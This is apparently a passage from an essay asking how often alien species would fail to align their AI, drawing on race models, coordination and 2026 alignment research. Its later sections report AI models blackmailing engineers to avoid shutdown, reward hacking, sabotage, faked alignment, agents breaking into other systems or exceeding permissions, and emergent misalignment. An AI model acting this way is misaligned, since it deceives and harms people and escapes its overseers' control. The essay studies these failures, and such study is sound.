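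Faster thinking may not speed up all of the work. Suppose that 40 of the 100 years needed to build the AI are spent building power stations and chip factories, and that another species thinks three times as fast as humans but can't build these any faster. It needs 40 + 60/3 = 60 years to build the AI and 150/3 = 50 to align it, so it succeeds even though it has no special talent for alignment. But the slow steps could be in alignment instead. The Oru wait a long time for results from each brood, so faster thinking would speed up their work on building AI more than their work on aligning it. They could also delay the AI until they were ready to align it, but whether they managed to would depend on their rivalries as well as their talents.

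A more capable species also gets more help from machines. It might still be able to check a machine that would outclass humans, and could then use that machine for alignment research before building anything it couldn't understand.

Some problems may be too hard for a species however long it works on them. Bostrom suggests that even a large number of ordinary minds might never solve a problem that has many interdependent parts and no steps that can be checked separately. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility that even the best human scientists can't solve alignment. It argues that humans can't safely hand the problem to an AI, because an AI clever enough to solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous, and humans couldn't tell whether its solution worked. It suggests making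 humans smarter as one alternative.

If alignment is too hard for humans, and most species that build AI have little more than the minimum ability needed for technology, most would fail for the same reason humans would. Only species that had evolved or engineered greater ability could expect to succeed. The failure rate would then depend heavily on how much more ability alignment requires than that minimum, which nobody has been able to measure even for humans.

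The debate over making humans smarter involves the same trade-off. Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017) maps the arguments in Bostrom's book, including that better minds would help humans prepare for superintelligent AI and that they are also a route to it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), whose title refers to human intelligence amplification, applies a "reversal test". Someone who thinks more intelligence would make things worse should say whether less would make them better, and if not, why the present level is best. The essay doesn't treat this as a proof, and it acknowledges that more intelligence would also empower people working to make AI more powerful.

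The test is harder to answer for species in general, since human intelligence would have to be the best level for any species that builds AI. Someone could reply that a much less intelligent species would be safer because it would never build AI. But the failure rate counts only species that build AI, so this reply doesn't affect it.

A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons why smarter humans might raise the risk from AI, doubts that intelligence brings good judgement about what to work on. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them are trying to reduce this risk. If such judgement improves little with intelligence, a more intelligent species would be better at building AI but not much better at noticing that it should be careful. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost nobody of average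 intelligence works on the problem either. Testing the commenter's claim would require knowing whether the share is larger among the most intelligent people, and by how much.

### Philosophy and technology

A species may be good at building AI but not at the philosophy needed to align it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) lists five ways humans with AI might do this. They could answer the questions first and program in the answers. They could learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. They could have AI learn philosophy from humans. They could stop technological progress some time after building AI and reflect for thousands or millions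 of years. Or they could build AIs that defer to their users and keep them safe until enough of those users have worked out the answers. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong with each, given competition, poor coordination and human frailty.

None of this depends on human biology, but another species might be better or worse at philosophy than humans. A species can be good enough at engineering to build AI without being good at philosophy, because engineers can find their mistakes by experiment. The Oru can tell that a chip design is bad when the chip fails, but they would see no such failure if their theory of what makes a reef worth keeping were wrong.

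In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai uses this difference to argue that AI will probably widen the gap between technical and philosophical progress. Developers can push an AI much harder in technical fields, where experiments can reveal its mistakes, and they have more commercial reason to do so. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replies that the gap might shrink. Animals have some capacity for technology but none for philosophy, and humans are only just capable of philosophy, so it may have more room for improvement. Shah calls these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong, though they fit Bostrom's comparison of the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

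Shah and Dai were discussing AI, but their disagreement also applies to species. If Shah is right, a species slightly more able than humans might be much better at philosophy and only somewhat better at engineering, and so better placed to align its AI. If Dai is right, the extra ability would go mostly into engineering, because a species can see and correct its engineering mistakes.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to side with Shah. Natural selection never favored true philosophical beliefs in humans, yet humans seem to have some, presumably as a by-product of general reasoning. Greater general ability should then bring greater philosophical ability. But the blogger concedes that good reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs consistent, in which case a thinker who starts from the wrong intuitions would end up with consistent but false beliefs.

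The essay also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that would partly make up for the lack of experiments. Developers would build several AIs that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one the philosophical questions. The Oru could similarly trust whichever of their schools of thought had the best record of forecasting the tides and the fish. Either approach would work only to the extent that methods that succeed on checkable questions also succeed on ones that can't be checked.

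How much philosophy a species needs depends on what it values and how good an outcome it needs. The Murn, with their one-line goal, would need less than the Oru. A commenter asked Dai whether a pretty good future might require much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai replied that there is a significant chance of such luck, but that relying on it would be unwise. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* is less hopeful, arguing that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of what values are, and that nobody has one, so the reasonable position for now is uncertainty.

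A species can get its philosophy wrong without building a misaligned successor. The Oru might wrongly conclude that artificial reefs are as good as ancestral ones and order an obedient machine to replace every reef in the ocean. They would lose what they cared about most but still control the machine. Such a mistake adds to the failure rate only if they build it into the goals of a machine that then takes control and prevents them from correcting it.

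## Whether a species can coordinate to go slowly

A species whose alignment research lags behind its AI research can still succeed by waiting. In the earlier example, humans would need 100 years to build superintelligent AI and 150 to learn to align it, so they would have to wait 50 years after learning how to build it. A single builder could decide to do that. If there are several builders, each has to worry that another will go ahead, and whoever skips the safety work may finish first.

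Rivalry between developers can make alignment fail even when the safety work is easy. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, has said that if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, he doesn't expect humanity to fail. Michael Dickens, who writes about the risk of extinction from AI, disagrees. He imagines a leading developer that knows how to align a superintelligent AI but needs time to do so. Its chief executive fears a competitor or wants power, so the company rushes ahead without aligning the AI, which kills everyone. Dickens accepts that a sufficiently careful developer could reduce this danger by building superintelligent AI first, but he thinks none of the leading companies has credibly shown that it would do the right thing.

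### A race between builders

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety rivals will give up. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

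A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If a team chooses safety level *t* while its rivals all choose *s*, and it wins with probability *P*, its expected payoff is

*Pt* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *e*)*s*.

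The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, the least able team possible can match the most able by taking no precautions while the most able takes them all. If µ is 4, dropping all precautions makes up only a quarter of the difference in skill.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach one gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

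Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose *s* and one of them then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

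*s* = µ / *en*.

If µ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions.

The Oru have two fairly friendly teams, with *e* = 0.5, while the Tesk have eight teams that hate each other, with *e* = 1. µ is 1 for both species. The Oru take full precautions, so their risk of disaster is zero. Each Tesk team takes only an eighth of full precautions, so the risk is 87.5%. Every Tesk team would be better off if they all took full precautions. Each would still win one time in eight, but its AI would then be certain to succeed, so its expected payoff would be eight times as high. But a team that took more care on its own would lose more often to the other seven. Halving their enmity would reduce the Tesk's risk to 75%, and merging into two teams that still hated each other would reduce it to 50%.

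Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses

*s*(*x*) = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. A weak team gives up little by cutting its precautions, since its own carelessness matters only if it wins, which it rarely does. Stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead. Even the ablest possible Oru team would take only two thirds of full precautions.

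If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or full precautions if Δ/*e* is above 1.

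The formulas give these risks of disaster for the two species:

| What each team knows | Oru, µ = 1 | Tesk, µ = 1 | Oru, µ = 4 | Tesk, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 88% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 89% | 5% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 89% | 12% | 59% |

Raising µ, the importance of skill, or lowering enmity, *e*, never raises the risk. Adding teams usually does, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

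The number of teams, their enmity and what they know about each other all depend on the species. But Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines µ, so two species that build AI in the same way might have a similar µ, however different their politics.

The model assumes that full precautions always work. If they worked only half the time, every payoff would halve, so the teams would make the same choices. With µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the Oru's risk would rise from zero to 50% and the Tesk's from 87.5% to 94%. Friendly rivals can take every precaution they know of and still fail if those precautions are inadequate.

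### Which species would have to race

The eight Tesk teams would all gain from an agreement to take full precautions, if someone could enforce it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what technology might do to a civilization that can't enforce such agreements. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humans have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

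Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

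The semi-anarchic condition has three parts. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And many people mainly pursue their own interests, while a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Those few would be enough to cause a catastrophe if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A race to build AI could cause one without them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the American bomb project would have done if the calculations had shown a 1% chance of ignition and it would have taken ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have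 wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would. Bostrom adds in a note that a race to superintelligent AI could put a leading developer in the same position.

A technological species need not meet any of the three conditions. Bostrom defines the third by a "recognizably human" range of motives, which another species might not have. Evolution tends to make animals that breed separately put their own interests first, but members of a colony that breeds through a single queen might not. Self-interested rivals could also get on well. Bostrom remarks that a nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

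Policing matters more if superintelligent AI takes few resources to build. A government can find the builders if they need large data centers, but a species would have to watch everyone if a few people could build it at home. Making its members kinder would help surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made destructive technologies by 5% or 10%, since a handful of people may be enough. Weaker AI could do much of the watching. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, continuous surveillance of every human would cost less than 1% of world output. A species could therefore solve its policing problem before it built superintelligent AI, though it would lose much of its privacy and risk tyranny. Domestic surveillance would not stop a race between states, and Bostrom thinks it might make one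 worse.

A race between states depends mainly on weak global governance. Any species that makes computers must be able to cooperate on a large scale, but that may be far short of cooperating across a whole planet. Humans trade computer chips across the world without any authority that could stop a powerful state from building AI. Still, a species doesn't need more than one state to develop technology. A species that could live only on one chain of islands might have united before it discovered electricity.

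A divided species could also unite once it recognized the danger, if it had enough time. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet Bostrom notes that decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A species that took a thousand years to get from its first computers to superintelligent AI would have far more time to build the necessary institutions than one that took a hundred.

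### The hive mind

Soares gives a hive mind as an example of a species that need not rush. The race model supports him, because a lone builder wins whatever it does and gains nothing by cutting its precautions. Any number of builders with no enmity between them would also take full precautions. But a planet might have several hives, and these might be hostile to each other. Ants cooperate closely within a colony but often fight neighbouring colonies. In the model, two intelligent colonies that hated each other would have a 50% risk of disaster if µ were 1 and neither knew its own capability or the other's.

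A hive mind might also hurry for reasons other than rivalry. The Oru are losing their reefs to acid water, so they would be tempted to switch on their ocean machine early even if they were all one mind.

A united species could still make a fatal mistake without noticing. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that would ruin even a well-coordinated civilization, because it would go ahead with them, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. His example of experts missing something important is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, and at most 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

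Dickens illustrates a similar danger for AI by imagining someone in 1765 who has to build a steam-powered vehicle and will die if it has a serious flaw. The only existing steam machines are pumps and other simple devices, none of which has ever needed brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle in 1769, without brakes, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. An engineer who survives a crash can add brakes, but a developer whose alignment methods worked on a weaker AI might lose control of a superintelligent one before making the small correction those methods needed. In what he calls an off-the-cuff estimate, Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over.

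Having rival builders can make such mistakes more likely. Suppose each builder has a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe AI to be safe, and that builders err independently. A hive mind, acting as a single builder, makes the mistake 10% of the time. If eight rivals can each switch on an AI without asking the others, at least one of them makes it 57% of the time. If all eight must approve, they approve an unsafe AI only once in 100 million times. Real builders would do worse than that, because they learn from each other and share errors. Still, a species clearly benefits from having many judges only if each can veto the decision.

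A hive mind may have no independent judges of its ideas. Bostrom worries that a world government could reduce useful competition between states and become a "single point of failure", and the same could be true of a hive. If it adopted a false theory of alignment, none of its members might have a reason to challenge it. If the members have separate brains, they can still disagree about facts even when their goals are identical, so the hive could isolate some of them and have them search for errors. It would also need to stop members from acting alone, since the one who most overestimated an AI's safety would be the most likely to switch it on. A hive that was literally one mind would find it harder to get a second opinion, although it could spend centuries on its experiments.

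Hive minds may also be rare among species that build AI, if competition drives technology. But rival colonies might develop technology for thousands of years until one of them absorbed the rest, and the race model depends only on how many builders there are when AI becomes possible. If hives are rare, they still do better than other species but have little effect on the overall failure rate. If hives fail 10% of the time and other species 50%, the overall rate is 30% when half of all builders are hives, and 48% when only one in twenty is. Soares's hope that most species succeed therefore depends on well-coordinated species being common.

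### Earth's record so far

Calls to slow the race on Earth grew during 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June, Anthropic proposed instead that the top companies develop a coordinated way to pause, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Their reasoning resembles the race model. According to The Decoder's summary, every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and the tools for coordinating don't exist yet.

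One company did slow down on its own. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted some of its research in July after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading lab to commit to slowing work on a model, in this case Astra, because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much safety measures can burden a company in such a race. The company estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them, and acknowledges that securing its research systems was expensive and delayed its work.

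Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings and that neither was stopping. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

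OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that training had resumed. These pauses show that a company in a fierce race will sometimes accept a delay of weeks when no law requires it. This is compatible with the race model, in which teams usually take some precautions, but it gives little evidence about whether any company would accept a delay of years.

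Governments also took some steps towards coordination. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump and China's President Xi agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead.

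At the end of that month, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

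Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to skip precautions unnoticed. Audits need not make the race worse by spreading knowledge. In the model, the danger comes from knowing how capable rivals are, and an auditor can check a company's precautions without telling its rivals how capable it is. But all six companies in the accord are American, so it does nothing to slow developers in China, which Trump wants to stay ahead of.

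## Which kind of AI a species builds first

Rivalry affects how carefully a species builds its AI, and the kind of AI it builds affects how much that care helps. Even if every species eventually discovered every way to build superintelligent AI, the order would still matter, because the first machine able to take control may determine whether its makers ever build another. If no early machine takes control, the early ones can still make later ones easier or harder to align.

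On Earth, the leading AI companies *pretrain* a neural network to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then *post-train* it to answer requests and finish tasks, partly by rewarding good results. A species could instead start with an untrained agent and reward it for success over millions of attempts, as DeepMind did in 2017 when its program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Or engineers could write a machine's goals and methods by hand, as IBM's engineers largely did for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

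| | Learns from its makers' writing first | Learns from reward alone | Designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its goals come from | Values and characters in the text, then post-training | Whatever earned reward | What its designers wrote down |
| What its makers can inspect | Behaviour, internal activity, and reasoning in their own language | Behaviour and internal activity | Every rule, if the system is small enough to understand |
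| What they can correct | The text, the examples and the rewards | The rewards and the training tasks | Any rule or goal directly |

If the Oru designed their ocean machine by hand, they could inspect it and find the line about reefs. But they would have had to write that line, and the machine would pursue whatever incomplete version they wrote. Nobody on Earth has built a general mind this way. Even a hand-designed system would contain a great deal that nobody wrote if it learned most of what it knew.

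Reward training requires people only to recognize success, not to state the goal, and the agent learns only what helps it score. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Nothing in its training had taught it what a race is. Training on text about boats would at least have taught it what its makers meant.

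### The case for Earth's path

Belrose and Pope were optimistic about Earth's path in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argued that developers can examine and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and that language models learn human values early because human writing is full of them. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. The researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this figure in a much more pessimistic reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

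Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, saw some of the same advantages that year in *Success without dignity*. The most capable models of the time had a lot of pretraining and very little reward training. Karnofsky thought this would give them many human-like concepts. He also thought the rewards could be mostly accurate, because a model trained this way had few chances to score better by deceiving or overpowering its supervisors. He guessed that the situation would get worse.

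Reward training did become much more important, and the results looked bad at first. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models with a lot of reward training cheated on software tests and often lied. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about this, but by January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. His main evidence was automated audits, in which one AI tries to lead a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on these audits between May and November 2025, OpenAI's and Google's also improved, and fairly simple changes to the training data had large effects. *Alignment will happen by default*, a post from late 2025, also reports much less cheating from reward training than its author expected, and less with each release.

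Developers on Earth also release models one after another and correct each using what they learned from the last. Transformer reports that fewer people now think alignment has to work the first time.

Leike doesn't think humans need to align superintelligent AI directly. They need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do the rest. Such a model would be easier to check than a superintelligent one, because human researchers could follow its work. This is one way the order of inventions could change a species' odds. Suppose the Oru would lose control of a superintelligent machine half the time if they worked alone, but only 20% of the time with the help of aligned machine researchers. If there is a 10% chance that those researchers are misaligned, and this would raise the risk to 80%, the overall risk is

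0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

With these numbers, the Oru should use machine researchers unless they are at least as likely to be misaligned as not.

A commenter under Leike's essay doubts that people could tell whether research done by AI models was sound. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes. The models also make small judgements at every stage of the work, too many for anyone to double-check them all.

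Leike said in January that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce, and that aligning a model whose actions they can't understand is an unsolved problem. A species may not spend long in the easy stage. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the Astra model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Leike also says it would be pretty easy to make a malicious version of Anthropic's model Claude that was just as capable. If so, making an AI easy to correct also makes it easier for someone to turn it malicious.

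### Knowing values and holding them

A machine trained to predict everything the Oru ever wrote would learn what the reefs mean to them. It would also learn how a reef poacher thinks, because predicting text requires imitating every kind of character in it. Post-training is supposed to select the character the Oru want. But the machine would have learned about both healthy reefs and approval from its reading, and if the supervisors approve whenever the reef is healthy, pursuing either one would earn the same rewards.

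Reward training could also weaken what the machine learned from the text. If rewards for results eventually made up most of the training, a machine first trained on text might end up much like an agent trained on reward alone.

People can make this case without thinking today's models are badly aligned. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that most current language models are pretty well aligned.

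### What models learn from stories about machines

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a species' own writing affects alignment. It compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when a lot was at stake.

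The team then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation in which it had to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. The misaligned action was always tempting, for instance because it would let the AI avoid a shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not like those in the other 1,503.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
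|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Identical post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one also trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs chose it less often than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove a bad behavior more easily when the model has seen it often. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results mainly show how a model predicts an AI will behave, and a capable agent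 might act differently.

This effect comes from human text. If the Oru have sagas full of loyal machines, a model trained on their writing might start out better behaved than one trained on human science fiction. The problem would also be easy to fix for any species that knew about it, since adding the good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a much larger model. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The team at Anthropic considered whether its own rewards had encouraged this, but now thinks the main reason was that the safety training included almost nothing but ordinary conversations. On this view, when the model had to act on its own, it drew on what it had read and continued the scenario as if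 it were a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar scenarios, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. The team then tried examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These were much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples.

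The improvements persisted through later reward training, which is evidence against the prediction that such training must erode them. But Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, yet still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Leike cites the near-zero blackmail score as a success, but for Sonnet 4.5 it is little evidence of good behavior in other kinds of scenarios.

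### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and wrote that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The result seems to support the pessimists, since the model had presumably learned from its earlier training data that enslaving people is wrong.

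Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it after training on bad advice about health, law and car repair. It also occurred in models that had never had safety training, so forgetting that training can't fully explain it. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

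Later experiments found high rates of misalignment in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers in the same fields. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training on medicine, finance or sport, using 168 questions from outside those fields.

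Low rates of misaligned answers are harder to interpret. In *Position* (2026), a paper sceptical of this research, models trained on harmless but unusual preferences gave such answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time. The rate was similar, 4%, in one earlier experiment with insecure code. A rate of a few percent therefore doesn't show that a model learned malice from malicious examples, though the effect of unusual preferences can hardly explain a rate of 35%.

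Much of the misbehaviour's content seems to come from human text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding the relevant persona in a model before anyone had trained it to misbehave. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns in their models, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

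Human-written text can also have this effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, produced it with people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers did more damage than the most popular ones. Perhaps the effect depends on the text being written as a reply, since the model learns how it should behave from text in that form.

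The training method seems to cause models to generalise from a narrow lesson to a broad one. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as a model learned its narrow data more thoroughly. They tried several training schedules to teach bad financial advice without causing general misbehaviour, but none made a meaningful difference.

A species that built its AI in another way might see different results. An agent that had learned everything from reward would not have learned about villains from stories, so narrow training could not bring them out. It might still learn a much broader lesson than its makers intended, but nobody can predict from these experiments what that lesson would be.

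### Rewards for cheating

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training task without doing what the designers wanted, as the boat did in its lagoon. It is a Goodhart effect, so any species that trains its machines with imperfect rewards should expect some of it. A species would most want to know whether a machine that learns to cheat also learns something worse.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to be aligned. Three remedies worked against this wider misalignment: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The last remedy suggests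 that human text was involved, because the rewards still favoured cheating and only its meaning had changed. Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in 2026. Those models cheated consistently but became misaligned in other ways only some of the time.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, without the documents, using only rewards on a wide range of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and often did so on new kinds of tasks, but they did no worse than before on tests of sabotage, deception and general character. Yudelson and Ivanov also told the model during training that reward hacking was evil, expecting that a model that cheated anyway might come to see itself as bad. It cheated less for a short time, then went back to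 cheating, and its behaviour did not otherwise change.

Both models could become broadly misaligned, since narrow training on bad examples made them so. Yudelson and Ivanov think the documents in the earlier study may have taught the model to see reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. They also admit their own training may have been too short or too weak.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that stronger training had worse results. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, it took long series of harmful actions to get a high score, including some that it had described as affecting real systems outside the test. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks. Systems from more than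 one developer got around restrictions during 2026, and Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed.

Hacker-Opus seemed aligned whenever there was no clear grader. The team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. OpenAI defines *reward-seeking* as pursuing what a grader rewards instead of what the designers intended, and notes that a model might do this to protect some other goal.

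Of these findings, reward-seeking is the most likely to occur on other planets. It also resembles the common flaw imagined earlier, which would give machines built by very different species the same kind of goal. But optimization itself produces only the pressure towards high scores. Whether that pressure becomes a general interest in graders seems to depend on a machine's training, because Kimi and GPT-OSS developed much less of this interest than Hacker-Opus did.

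A machine that learned from reward alone could be worse than Hacker-Opus, because it would lack the character that Hacker-Opus acquired from human text and earlier post-training. Hacker-Opus presumably fell back on that character when no grader was in view.

The gains that Kutasov and colleagues reported persisted through reward training, while Hacker-Opus became willing to do serious harm. The difference may be due to how much of the training each model could cheat on. If so, the later advantage of Earth's path depends on developers keeping their rewards accurate. Anthropic said in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

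### Tests that models recognize

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model when releasing it in September 2026. One test measured how often models exceeded their permissions when given difficult or impossible tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did.

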